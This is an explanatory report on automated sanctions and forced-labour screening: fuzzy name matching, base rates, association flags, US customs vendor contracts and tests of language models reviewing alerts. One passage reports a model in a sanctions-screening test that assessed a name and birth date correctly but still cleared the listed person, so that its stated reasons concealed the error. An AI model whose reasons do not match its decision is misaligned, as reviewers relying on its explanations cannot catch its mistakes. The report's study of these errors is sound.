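# Automated risk flags in sanctions, trade compliance and due diligence: errors, feedback loops and the means to contest them

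## How automated risk screening works and whom it scores

Automated risk screening uses software to check people, companies, payments and shipments for signs that dealing with them would break a law or a company's own rules. Banks screen customers and payments for breaches of economic sanctions, which are government bans on business with a named person, firm or country. Importers screen their suppliers for links to forced labour, because US law bars goods made with it. Customs agencies screen incoming cargo for forced labour, smuggling and unpaid tariffs. The client is the organisation that uses the system and acts on its output. The vendor sells the client the data, scores or software. The target is the person, firm, region or group of workers that the system flags as a possible problem.

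Clients have good reason to screen. Liability for sanctions breaches is generally strict, so a bank can face a penalty for paying a sanctioned party even if nobody there knew who the party was.

Tarvena, a fictional firm in Izmir, Turkey, casts aluminium pump housings and employs 140 people. Its largest customer, a pump manufacturer in Ohio, pays it in dollars by bank transfer. Tarvena's name differs by one letter from that of Tarvina, another fictional firm, a trading company abroad that the US government has sanctioned. The two companies have never dealt with each other. Tarvena buys its metal from a trader, and one of the trader's suppliers is a smelter in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China that is the main focus of US rules on forced labour. Tarvena's managers do not know whether any of that smelter's aluminium has reached their foundry.

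### From a published list to a frozen payment

Tarvena's trouble with its name starts with the listing of another party, Tarvina. A listing is a formal, published act by which a government names a party as sanctioned or restricted. Tarvina is on the main American sanctions list, the Specially Designated Nationals list, which the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps. Banks often get such lists through vendors, according to the *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019) from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks. The vendor merges lists from several governments, removes duplicates and adds foreign spellings. Many banks then add grey lists, which contain names from their own investigations.

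Software compares these lists with the bank's records at two points. Customer screening covers account holders and their owners, and some banks repeat it daily. Payment screening checks a transfer before the money moves, and can cover the sender, the recipient, the banks in between and the free-text line where the payer describes the payment. Tarvena has no account at the Ohio company's bank, so that bank's software screens it only as a name in the recipient field. The name is close to "Tarvina", so the software sends an alert to a compliance analyst.

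OFAC rewrote its advice to such analysts in September 2026. The analyst should first find out which list produced the hit because, OFAC notes, screening tools often mix its lists with those of other agencies (such as the FBI's Most Wanted list), vendors and the user's own company. The analyst should then compare the full listing with everything the bank knows about the payee: addresses, registration numbers and, for individuals, nationality and date of birth. OFAC acknowledges that many potential matches are false, and a bank that can reasonably rule out a match may make the payment.

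If the match holds and no licence or exemption applies, the bank must block the money or reject the payment. Blocking means freezing the funds in a separate interest-bearing account that nobody can draw on without OFAC's permission. The bank rejects the payment when the deal is illegal but no blocked person has a stake in it, as with some trade with a sanctioned country. According to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a bank told to wire money to a blocked person should freeze it and report to OFAC within ten business days. An analyst who mistakes Tarvena for Tarvina would therefore freeze the Ohio company's money and leave Tarvena unpaid.

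The analyst now gets less help with a doubtful case. OFAC used to tell banks that found several similarities to call its hotline. The hotline still takes questions about the guidance, but OFAC now states that it does not confirm matches or false positives. Much then depends on whether the listing includes details such as Tarvina's address and registration number, which would settle the matter, or only a name. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2026) reports that OFAC removed 84 names in July 2026, including targets from more than 20 years ago whose entries held too little identifying information for effective screening.

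### Detained cargo and lost orders

The aluminium involves a different client, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices imports. The law firm Foley & Lardner summarises CBP's June 2026 guide to its forced-labour enforcement in *What Every Multinational Should Know About … the New CBP Supply Chain* (2026). Aluminium is among CBP's high-priority sectors, and US law presumes that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involve forced labour. If CBP's data connect a shipment of pump housings with the Xinjiang smelter, officers can detain it at the port. The Ohio importer then generally has 30 days to respond, and 180 days to protest if CBP goes on to exclude the goods. For metals, CBP may expect records of mining, smelting, refining, casting and finishing. Tarvena holds the casting records, but the rest are with companies that the importer may never have heard of.

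A company can lose an order over its risk score without any official taking part. Suppose a newspaper names Tarvena's metal trader in an article on forced labour. A vendor attaches the article to the trader's record, and its software also raises the risk scores of the trader's customers. A purchasing manager in Ohio sees Tarvena's new grade and places next year's order with another foundry, and Tarvena may notice only that it didn't get the order.

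### Scores, flags, decisions and listings

People in the trade use several of these terms loosely, but the differences matter to a target. A risk score is a number or grade that states how likely or how serious a suspected problem is. A flag is the signal a system raises when a score or match passes a set threshold. It is only a reason to look further, and the Wolfsberg Group writes that an alert "is not, by itself, an indication of sanctions risk". The decision is what the client does next, such as paying, freezing funds, detaining goods, asking for documents or dropping the supplier. A listing is a government's public act against a named party.

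Tarvina can petition OFAC to remove its listing, and since June 2026 it can do so through an online portal. Tarvena cannot petition for removal because it has no listing, although it has scores, flags and perhaps a frozen payment.

### How the software arrives at a score

The oldest technique is fuzzy name matching, which finds names that are similar but not identical. OpenSanctions, a German data company, describes its system in *Tuning the matching algorithm*. A search index first pulls a broad set of candidates from the lists. A second program then scores each candidate between 0 and 1, and any score at or above the threshold counts as a match.

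OFAC's free search tool has long relied on a formula called Jaro-Winkler, together with Soundex, a code for how a word sounds. Jaro-Winkler starts by counting the letters that two names share in roughly the same positions. With *m* shared letters, names of length *a* and *b*, and *t* shared letters out of order (counted in pairs), the basic score is

J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

"Tarvena" and "Tarvina" have seven letters each and share six in the same order, so J = (6/7 + 6/7 + 1)/3, or about 0.905. The formula then adds a bonus for up to four matching opening letters, which gives J + 0.1 × 4 × (1 − J), or about 0.943. Soundex, which keeps the first letter and turns the main consonants into digits, gives both names the code T615. According to a description of OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* from before a 2021 upgrade, the software compares both whole names and name parts, and reports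 the higher result on a scale to 100.

Whether a score of 94 raises a flag depends on the threshold the client chooses. OFAC does not recommend one, saying that the facts of each search differ. Thomson Reuters, which sells trade-compliance software, tells its users that most customers choose 80 percent. OpenSanctions uses a default of 0.7 and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for clients who want few false alarms. On spelling alone, Tarvena scores above all of these thresholds.

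Better systems compare more than the spelling of names. The matcher that OpenSanctions recommends lowers the score when the country, address or date of birth differs, which should help Tarvena if the bank passes those details to the software. The company also acknowledges higher error rates when matching across writing systems, including Arabic, Chinese and many Indian scripts. A score can also change while the target stays the same. After adding an algorithm to its search tool in January 2021, OFAC advised users to repeat their tests because results might differ (*What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search*, 2021).

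A match score is not a probability either, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance that the system has found the right person. In the scoring table of FullCircl, a vendor of customer-checking software, an exact name match on a press or political-office record scores 0.6. An exact match with the wrong country scores 0.7, while a fuzzy match where both the country and the year of birth agree scores only 0.5.

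Entity resolution is the harder task of working out which of millions of records, from company registers, shipping documents and court files, describe the same firm. The software groups records that might match, compares their names, addresses, registration numbers and directors, and merges those that agree closely enough. It can then join the merged records into an ownership graph, a network in which each point is a person or company and each line is a shareholding, a directorship, a shared address or a shipment. To find risk, the system starts from a listed party and flags every person or company within a set number of links.

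Sanctions law makes a tool of this kind necessary because OFAC treats a company as blocked when blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. If one sanctioned man owns 30 percent of a firm and another owns 25, the firm is blocked even if it appears on no list, and a name search will miss it. Other links in a graph carry much less information. A customs notice on the vendor Sayari, reproduced in HigherGov's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA)/FL Targeting Analytic Tool (Sayari)* (2025), lists identifying people and companies at shared addresses among the product's uses. OFAC cautions that many businesses may have the same registered address and that an address match alone may not be enough. Similarly, shipping records may show that the Xinjiang smelter sold to the trader and that the trader sold to Tarvena without showing whose metal went into the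 housings.

News screening looks for allegations that no government has made official. Banks call this material negative news or adverse media. According to the National Law Review, the Wolfsberg Group treats it separately from list screening and recognises no single agreed method. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can do much of the reading. The software collects articles that mention a name. The model then separates articles about the target from those about a namesake, labels the alleged misconduct, distinguishes rumours from charges or convictions, and produces a grade and a short summary for the analyst. If the model mistakes a namesake for the target, the error carries through to the summary, which may read as smoothly as a correct one.

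Predictive scoring can flag a shipment without an allegation against any particular person or company. In the simplest kind, an analyst assigns points, say 40 for aluminium, 30 for a supply route that touches China and 10 for a new importer, and the system flags any shipment that reaches 70. In a statistical version, software derives the weights by comparing past shipments in which inspectors found a breach with those in which they did not. If the inputs are only country, product and route, a foundry that traces every billet gets the same score as a careless foundry in the same country that ships the same product by the same route.

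### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose a bank screens 10,000 payments, 10 of which actually go to a sanctioned party. These numbers are invented to illustrate the terms.

| | Payee is sanctioned | Payee is not sanctioned |
|---|---|---|
| System raises a flag | 8 true positives | 200 false positives |
| System raises no flag | 2 false negatives | 9,790 true negatives |

A false positive is a flag on a target that does not have the suspected property, and a false negative is a target that has the property and gets no flag. The base rate is how common the property is among everyone screened, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 208, or about 4 percent. Recall is the share of true cases that get flagged, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. If the bank lowers its threshold, it may catch the two payments it missed but will flag more innocent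 payees. If it raises the threshold, it will flag fewer innocent payees but may miss more guilty ones.

Statisticians use "false positive rate" for the share of innocent cases that get flagged, but compliance staff often use it for the share of flags that are wrong. For the same screening results, the first rate is 2 percent (200 of 9,990) and the second is 96 percent (200 of 208).

All these measures depend on someone being able to find out the truth. This is usually possible for a name match, where the question is whether Tarvena and Tarvina are the same entity. Finding out whether a batch of aluminium involved forced labour may require access to a smelter and to workers who can speak freely. A country-and-sector score is even harder to check because it describes a group. A "high risk" score for a whole trade can still be correct when one firm in it is found to have done nothing wrong.

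### What US customs has bought

Procurement notices and vendors' press releases make CBP's purchases unusually visible. Its best-known supplier is Altana, a New York company that uses AI to map supply chains. In 2023 CBP hired Altana to find goods made with forced labour, under a contract worth $2.85 million in its first year and nearly $10 million over three years, as Axios reported in *AI startup Altana wins DHS contract* (2023). A two-year contract followed in 2025. According to Axios, in *CBP taps Altana's AI for trade enforcement*, it covers trade enforcement, forced labour, narcotics and faster customs clearance, and begins with a pilot on "hundreds of millions" of line items from import records. CBP will also evaluate AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that predict wrong tariff codes and false declarations of origin.

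Altana (2025) says more than 3,000 CBP agents use its product. In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent, forecast another contract for Altana, worth $20 million to $50 million and to be awarded without competing bids. According to the notice, the tool maximises revenue by "increasing targets of opportunity" (HigherGov, *Trade Enforcement Tool for U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, 2026).

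Other vendors sell related tools. Exiger (2025) announced a multi-million-dollar contract in October to detect illicit transshipment, the routing of goods through a third country to hide where they came from. Its software also scores shipments in real time. Kharon, whose risk data CBP first bought in 2023, expanded its agreement in December 2025, and Kharon (2025) describes the main use as enforcement of the Xinjiang import law. Sayari (2022) won $7.8 million for trade analytics in November 2022, and Sayari (2026) announced an expanded multi-year contract in February 2026. Sayari says investigators can use its ownership data to screen thousands of companies in a batch and send high-risk shipments for physical examination. CBP has also begun a two-year partnership with Tru Identity, a trade-compliance platform, according to *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement*,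 a Bloomberg story republished by SupplyChainBrain.

None of these announcements reports precision, recall or the number of flags that proved wrong. Sayari advertises "zero-hallucination AI" and promises enforcement staff full confidence in the accuracy of their findings. Sayari blogger Ben Power writes in *Screening Millions of Import Shipments* that investigators confirm a violation in 75 percent of the cases that network mapping turns up, against 35 to 40 percent for ordinary document review. He calls network mapping three times more predictive, though by his figures it is about twice as predictive, and he names no dataset, period or method. CBP told other customs agencies that AI finds high-risk shipments "with greater accuracy than traditional methods", but its slides, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Supply Chain Management* (2025), give no figure to support this.

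In November 2023 the chairman and the ranking member of the Senate Finance Committee (2023) asked DHS whether anyone tested CBP's trade tools for validity and bias before use, whether vendors supplied validation studies, and whether importers and exporters received notice and could challenge a decision that rested on AI output. The think tank New America, in *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, found that only 16 percent of the department's contractor-built AI uses came with information on performance. The department's 2025 inventory lists 83 uses at CBP alone, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). CBP publishes statistics on forced-labour enforcement only in aggregate, to protect sensitive law-enforcement and trade information, so an outsider cannot trace a detention to a particular vendor's flag. The tools may well be accurate, and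 CBP may have test results that show it, but Tarvena has no way to find out.

### Who has a contract with whom

The vendor answers to whoever pays it, which may be a bank, an importer or CBP. Tarvena has no contract with the vendor, CBP or the bank that froze the payment. Its contract with the Ohio company covers pump housings, not the data that company buys about its suppliers. The smelter is even further removed from these arrangements, as are its workers, whom the forced-labour rules exist to protect.

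Altana's "product passports" let an importer send CBP a file on a product's whole supply chain before the goods ship. Altana's chief executive, Evan Smith, told the Journal of Commerce (2025) that a customs officer might ask about a second-tier supplier, one that sells to the importer's own supplier, and the importer could then upload documents in that supplier's support. This is quicker than a dispute over detained cargo, but the supplier still depends on the importer to answer, and an importer with three other foundries to choose from may not think the paperwork worthwhile.

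Several clients may also rely on the same data. Altana markets to importers the AI models that CBP uses for enforcement, and Kharon (2023) lists global companies and financial institutions among the users of the platform it sold to CBP. SupplyChainBrain reports that Janet Labuda, a trade consultant at the shipping group Maersk, tells clients who doubt the data that at least they will be "on the same sheet of music" as customs. But if the vendor has wrongly joined Tarvena's record to the Xinjiang smelter's, the importer's check and the government's check will agree because both rely on the same mistake.

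## False positives and base rates in name matching

A mistaken-identity flag arises when a target's name resembles that of a listed party but the two are different people or firms. The listing itself may be correct. The US government may have had good reason to sanction Tarvina, and the error is treating Tarvena as Tarvina. Similarly, the credit agency TransUnion marked Sergio Ramirez as a possible match to OFAC's list because he shared a first and last name with people on it, and his lawsuit reached the US Supreme Court.

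### Measuring how close two names are

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the most common measure in sanctions screening, according to Kim and Yang (2024) in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening*. It is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. "Kim" and "Gim" are one edit apart, as are "Tarvena" and "Tarvina". To compare names of different lengths, software can divide the distance by the length of the longer name and subtract the result from 1. Tarvena and Tarvina then score 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, compared with 0.94 under Jaro-Winkler.

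Neither formula contains any knowledge of names, as two short pairs show.

| Pair | Same name? | Edits | Edit similarity | Jaro-Winkler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yusuf / Youssef | Yes, one Arabic name in two spellings | 3 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Hasan / Hakan | No, two different Turkish names | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Changing "Yusuf" to "Youssef" takes three edits (adding an *o*, adding an *s* and replacing a *u* with an *e*), so the edit similarity is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. The two spellings share four letters in the same order, which gives a Jaro score of (4/5 + 4/7 + 1)/3, or 0.79. Jaro-Winkler adds a bonus for matching opening letters, but these spellings share only the first, so the score rises to just 0.81. "Hasan" and "Hakan", which are different names, share four of their five letters, including the first two, and score 0.89. Any Jaro-Winkler threshold low enough to match Yusuf with Youssef will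 therefore also match Hasan with Hakan.

Banks usually compare full names, so a shared surname raises similarity scores. Some programs also split names into words to cope with changes in word order. The token-set method compares several combinations of the shared and remaining words in two names and keeps the highest score. If one name contains every word of the other, the result is a perfect match. This helps when a listed person drops a middle name, but an innocent Ali Hasan also fully matches any listed person whose longer name includes both words.

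Kim and Yang describe a common Dutch scorecard that gives 70 percent of the weight to the name and 15 percent each to the date and place of birth, which count only if they match exactly. A person with exactly the same name as someone on a sanctions list but a different date and place of birth scores 70, so a bank would flag them at a threshold of 70 but not at 80.

### Why transliterated names collide

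Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels, so whoever puts a name into Latin letters has to supply them. Officials in Cairo and Istanbul do this differently, so the same name can appear as Abd al-Rahman or Abdurrahman. Persian uses a version of the Arabic script but pronounces some letters differently, so the Arabic Dawud becomes Davud. Russian has several competing systems for Latin spelling, which produce Yevgeny, Evgeny and Evgenii. Different Chinese names can also become identical in Latin letters. Passports and payment forms usually omit the tone marks from pinyin, the standard Latin spelling, and several surnames with different characters all become "Li".

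When a name has many spellings, a bank needs a lower matching threshold to catch the listed person, but that also flags unrelated people. Many names can also share one spelling, in which case even an exact match is weak evidence that the customer is the listed person. The make-up of the lists adds to both problems, since the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, according to *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025). A customer called Hassan Ahmadi therefore has more entries to be mistaken for than one called Gareth Pritchard.

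Common names cause false matches even without spelling differences. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers and national identity numbers, and addresses in different cities. A rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had used in production gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

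Banks have reason to tolerate false matches, because stricter matching can miss a sanctioned person. In February 2023 a sanctioned man opened an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland, with a British passport. The name on it differed from the UK sanctions list by one changed and one added letter in the forename, a missing middle name and one changed letter in the surname. The penalty notice, quoted in Scottish Financial Review's *Bank of Scotland fined for Halifax Russia breach* (2026), describes the letter changes as "common equivalents in Russian to English translations". The software raised no sanctions alert. A separate check for politically exposed persons (people in or close to public office) flagged him, but a member of staff wrongly concluded that he was no longer on the UK list. The bank processed 24 payments in 16 days, according to K&L Gates' *OFSI Fines the Bank of Scotland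 for Sanctions Breach* (2026). A lower threshold might have caught him at the start, but it would also have flagged more people who merely have similar names.

### One listed customer in 100,000

That cost depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank has one million customers, of whom 10 are truly on a sanctions list. Its software catches 85 percent of listed customers and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else.

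On average the software catches 8.5 of the 10 listed customers. It also flags 0.5 percent of 999,990 innocent customers, which is about 5,000 people. Precision is 8.5 / (8.5 + 5,000), or roughly 0.2 percent, so a flagged customer has about one chance in 590 of being the listed person. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and wrong-flag rate *f*,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising recall to 100 percent would add only 1.5 correct flags, and the 5,000 wrong ones would remain. For half of its flags to be correct, the bank would have to cut the wrong ones from 5,000 to between eight and nine per million customers.

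Real base rates may be lower still. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, draws on annual returns from regulated firms. Among those that reported automated or repeat screening, 95 percent had found no true match among their clients since 2022, and 98 percent had found none among the payments they screened. At the firms with no client matches, staff judged every client alert they resolved in that time to be a false positive. The figures can't show how many listed clients the firms missed, because a firm finds only the matches that its software flags and its analysts recognise.

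Screening can still be useful when its precision is low. The bank in the example has narrowed a million customers to about 5,000, and that group contains most of the listed customers. The danger is that someone closes a flagged account without checking the customer's date of birth. Even that check can fail when records are poor. The FCA found customer files in which the date of birth was missing, incomplete or a placeholder, so it couldn't be used to clear a namesake.

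### Where the "90 to 95 percent" comes from

Vendors and consultants often say that 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false. Davies' *Secondary Sanctions Screening*, a consultancy's web page, applies the figure to sanctions alerts. Kim and Yang put false hits at over 90 percent in their introduction without citing a source. In an earlier guest post on the site of DataVisor, a fraud-detection company, Furst (2017) attributes the range to a report by the accounting firm PwC (*End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*).

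Furst's figure, however, is for transaction monitoring, in which software looks for suspicious patterns in a customer's payments, such as a run of cash deposits just below a reporting limit. Sanctions screening has a different base rate and different kinds of error, so a figure for one is weak evidence about the other. No primary study with a sample of banks and a stated method has been found as the source of the range for either kind of alert.

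According to JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*, EU lawmakers wrote that "the large majority" of payments flagged in transaction screening turn out not to involve a listed party, though they gave no figure. They saw these false positives as an obstacle to instant payments and regulated how banks screen such payments.

By the arithmetic above, 95 percent may even be too low for customer screening. A bank with 10 listed customers in a million and a recall of 85 percent would have to limit its wrong flags to about 160 for the share of wrong flags to be as low as 95 percent. The share also depends on whether the bank counts customers or alerts, since one customer may set off several alerts against different list entries. A bank can't use the percentage to judge its own system without knowing the unit, the lists and the threshold behind it.

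### A test at the Federal Reserve

Jeffrey Allen and Max Hatfield, staff at the US Federal Reserve Board, tested whether large language models could do better than fuzzy matching. For their September 2025 working paper, which gives their own views and not the Fed's, they took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists as of March that year. They paired each one with four strings: an identical copy, a different way of writing the same thing, a deceptively similar name or address, and an unrelated one, for a total of 2,756 pairs. For example, "Havin Bank Limited" should match "Havin Bank Ltd" but not "Haven Banking Co."

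Allen and Hatfield tested one larger and one smaller model from each of four families (Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Mistral and Amazon's Nova). They gave each model a few worked examples and had it rate, from 0 to 100, how likely a pair was to match. They scored the same pairs with Levenshtein, Jaro-Winkler, two word-based methods and a "weighted ratio", which runs several fuzzy methods, adjusts their scores and keeps the highest. A pair counted as a match if its score reached a threshold, and they averaged the results over thresholds from 80 to 95.

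The fuzzy methods gave similar scores to true variants and deceptive lookalikes. The language models mostly scored the lookalikes below 10 and the true variants above 90, so the choice of threshold hardly affected their results. The larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the weighted ratio, the best of the fuzzy methods, and found 11 percent more true matches. The smaller models produced 80 percent fewer false positives than the weighted ratio and found about as many true matches as the larger models.

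Allen and Hatfield found that the models' gain in true matches over the average fuzzy method was 40 percent on raw text. It fell to about 17 percent once they had cleaned the text and spelled out common abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "St", and to 11 percent when they also used the weighted ratio. A short list of abbreviations can thus provide much of the models' advantage in finding matches. The larger models cut false positives by around 90 percent in every comparison.

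The larger models, however, took an average of 180 seconds to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds. Kim and Yang note that a global bank may handle more than 200,000 payment requests a day. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, making one comparison for each of 200,000 payments would take 25 hours if the bank ran them one after another.

Allen and Hatfield reduced the run time with a cascade, in which faster methods handle the easy cases. Identical strings score 100 immediately. For other pairs, the program computes the weighted ratio, changes scores below 45 to 0 and scores above 98 to 100, and sends only the rest to a language model. Tarvena and Tarvina, which score about 86, would go to the model. The cascade cut the larger models' average time from 180 to 99 seconds, and the fastest of them, Mistral Large, took 49 seconds. It cut the smaller models' average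 from 135 to 82 seconds, and the fastest of those, Llama 4 Scout, took 46 seconds. Accuracy was nearly the same in every version. A bank could also use the model only on names that the old software has already flagged. At 0.45 seconds each, the 5,000 flags in the example would take less than 40 minutes.

If the improvements carried over in full to the bank with a million customers, wrong flags would fall from 5,000 to 400, and correct ones would rise from 8.5 to about 9.4. Precision would be 9.4 / 409.4, or 2.3 percent, so about 98 of every 100 flags would still be wrong. The 4,600 people no longer wrongly flagged would benefit greatly, but the improvements would do little for the 400 who still were.

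These improvements may not fully carry over to a bank. Half of the test pairs were true matches, compared with one customer in 100,000 in the example. A matcher that finds 90 percent of true pairs and wrongly accepts 1 percent of false ones has a precision of 99 percent in a half-and-half test, but less than 0.1 percent at the bank, so test precision is a poor guide for a bank. The relative cut in false positives is more likely to carry over, but only if the bank's lookalikes resemble those in the test, where OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the close variants. Allen and Hatfield checked its output in small batches and kept GPT-4o out of the main comparison, but other language models may still do better on variants written by a language model than on the messy names in real payment messages.

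The test also contained no personal names. Its strings came from ten countries, including the United States, Germany, France and Spain, all of which mainly use the Latin alphabet. Allen and Hatfield chose countries whose strings they felt able to check themselves, and they warn that cleaning up text is less reliable for names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The results are therefore least informative about the languages that OFAC's lists draw on most heavily.

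The test measured only whether a model could tell if two strings were the same name or address, so a model with a perfect score would still match the two people named Khalid Mehmood.

### Personal names and other scripts

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, November 2026) reported a screening test on personal names. Huyut used 7,103 entries for individuals on the UK and EU sanctions lists to create 12,200 synthetic customers, of whom 1,200 were listed persons. The rest included namesakes with other birth dates, people with similar surnames, and a general population. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, wrote the names as such a bank might record them. A fuzzy-matching program with a threshold of 85 then screened all the customers.

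The program found every listed customer whose name matched the list exactly, had its words in a different order or was missing a part. It found only 69 percent of those with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name, and 90.5 percent of those with a Turkish spelling of a name originally written in Cyrillic. The missed customers never reached an analyst or a language model, so no later step could catch them.

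Three language models with openly available weights then reviewed the alerts under a written bank policy. Fuzzy matching alone had flagged 135.5 innocent customers per 1,000 screened. A rule that dismissed alerts with conflicting birth dates reduced this to 24.4, and the models reduced it to between 0.6 and 16.9. The models also wrongly cleared some listed people, but Huyut's registered analysis found them no less safe than the date rule, within a margin of two percentage points. He later traced this result to 21 customers whose birth dates his program had built incorrectly. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6 to 2.2 percent of the listed customers. One model often assessed the name and date correctly but still cleared the person, so a reviewer who read only its reasons would have found no error.

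Huyut recommends using a simple rule to check dates and escalating every doubtful name match. He tested on synthetic customers, about a tenth of whom were on a list, so his wrong-flag rates apply to that test population and not to a real bank's customers.

Smith and colleagues released 755,540 pairs of actual records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources, most of them judged by OpenSanctions' own analysts. On a sample of these pairs, the rule-based matcher had a recall of 99 percent and a precision of 84 percent, while GPT-4o reached 99 percent on both. The precision figures look high mainly because 77 percent of the pairs are true matches. Among the pairs that did not match, the rule-based matcher wrongly accepted about 62 percent and GPT-4o about 4 percent. This 94 percent reduction is close to what Allen and Hatfield found with other data.

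These were hard cases, since a search index had already removed the obviously different pairs. The language models still tended to miss true matches when one record was in Latin letters and the other in Cyrillic or Arabic, and to treat small errors, such as a date that was off by one day, as proof of a different person. Pairs in different scripts have little effect on the overall scores because they make up fewer than 4 percent of the total. OpenSanctions now uses two models to merge records from different watchlists, according to its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026). The first model judges whether the records match, the second checks for reasons to doubt that judgment, and a person decides if the two disagree.

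### Which names attract more wrong matches

For these reasons, people with Arabic, Persian, Russian or Chinese names probably receive more wrong flags than others, but there are few direct measurements. Huyut reports the share of listed people the software missed for each type of name, but gives wrong flags only for all innocent customers combined. Allen and Hatfield left out personal names. The FCA's review criticises firms whose systems handle names outside the Latin alphabet badly, but doesn't break down false alerts by the origin of the name.

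The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from outside banking. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) gave language models 601 pairs of names belonging to the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and an equal number of pairs belonging to different people. The names were in either Latin letters or Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. When the question was in English, Google's small model Gemma-2-2b wrongly matched the names of different people in 78 percent of cases in Devanagari and 58 percent in Latin letters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 15 and 6 percent.

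Missed matches also varied by script. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, almost never confused different people, but when asked in Marathi it recognised the same person in 35 percent of cases in Latin letters and only 8.5 percent in Devanagari. Gopal and colleagues found that shifting the model's threshold for answering yes corrected much of its poor performance in Devanagari. A single threshold for all scripts can therefore produce unequal error rates even when the model has picked up most of the relevant information. The models are small, and the task is unusual because no spelling rule connects a pseudonym with a birth name, so the percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for sanctions screening.

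Name matching can also fail for simpler reasons. The FCA found systems that skipped one-word names by default, although many people in Indonesia and Afghanistan have only one name. In others, an honorific lowered a listed person's score below the threshold. A wider search can catch more of the listed people these systems miss, but it also flags more innocent customers. Huyut added a second search based on embeddings, which turn each name into a list of numbers so that software can find similar names across scripts. Detection rose from 69 to 74 percent for the Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names and from 90.5 to 96 percent for the Cyrillic ones, while the number of innocent customers flagged rose from 135.5 to 176.6 per 1,000.

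## Flags by association: places, owners, ethnic groups and news reports

An association flag rests on a target's place, owners, trading partners, ethnicity or press coverage, and not on its own proven conduct. Tarvena's metal trader, for example, deals with a smelter in Xinjiang, but it is unclear whether those dealings reveal anything about Tarvena's aluminium pump housings. A bank can compare addresses and registration numbers to confirm that Tarvena is not Tarvina, but this won't settle the question about the aluminium, because nobody disputes who Tarvena and its trader are or where the smelter is.

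An association flag infers conduct from a fact about the target. The fact (the factory is in Xinjiang) may be accurate while the inference (the factory uses forced labour) is wrong. The flag's precision is the share of targets with the association that also have the conduct. If six in ten factories in a district take workers from a coercive programme, a flag on every factory there has a precision of 60 percent. Better name matching cannot raise that figure, because the software has already identified every factory correctly. Raising it requires evidence about individual factories.

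An association flag can therefore benefit from a high base rate. A bank looking for listed customers may be searching for one person in 100,000, so nearly all its flags are wrong, but a crude flag on everybody in a region where abuse is common may be right more often than not. Much of the argument over Xinjiang is about how common abuse is there, and who should have to show that a particular shipment is an exception.

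### Four cases

A high risk score for a region may be correct, but it becomes a false positive when a purchasing manager takes it to mean that a particular factory there uses forced labour and the factory does not. A dashboard that displays only the word "high" makes this mistake more likely.

When a listed party owns half of a company, the law itself makes the association decisive. OFAC's 50 percent rule blocks the company whatever it does, so the flag requires no inference about its conduct. At 49 percent the company is not automatically blocked, and the flag becomes a guess about who controls it. The effect of ownership can also depend on the agency and the date. The US Commerce Department wrote a rule extending its export controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended it. In November the department prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to the law firm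 Thompson Hine (2026).

Suppose a Uyghur family runs a fabric shop in Istanbul and buys all its cloth from Turkish mills. Uyghurs are the mostly Muslim people whose homeland is Xinjiang, and news articles often mention them together with forced labour, almost always as its victims. Software that scores a business by the words found near its name or its owners' names could raise the shop's risk grade for that reason alone. This would be a clear error, and the US import rules on Xinjiang do not justify it, since they cover goods from the region and from listed companies, not goods that Uyghurs sell.

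The ethnicity of a factory's workers can be weak evidence of forced labour. Xinjiang's authorities have moved Uyghur workers to factories elsewhere in China, and Congress asked in a law for an assessment of goods made in any part of the country by "Uyghurs, Kazakhs, Kyrgyz, Tibetans, or members of other persecuted groups". But the law describes forced labour as work that a government scheme extracts through the threat of a penalty, or from people who did not volunteer. A Uyghur engineer who applied for a job in Shanghai looks the same on a staff list as a worker whom officials sent there. Software that counts Uyghur names flags both, and an employer can avoid the flag by refusing to hire Uyghurs.

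US law does presume forced labour from nationality alone in one case, that of North Korean workers. A separate statute applies the presumption to goods they produced anywhere in the world (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026, *New Compliance Tools*). Importers can rebut it only with clear and convincing evidence.

### How the Xinjiang presumption works

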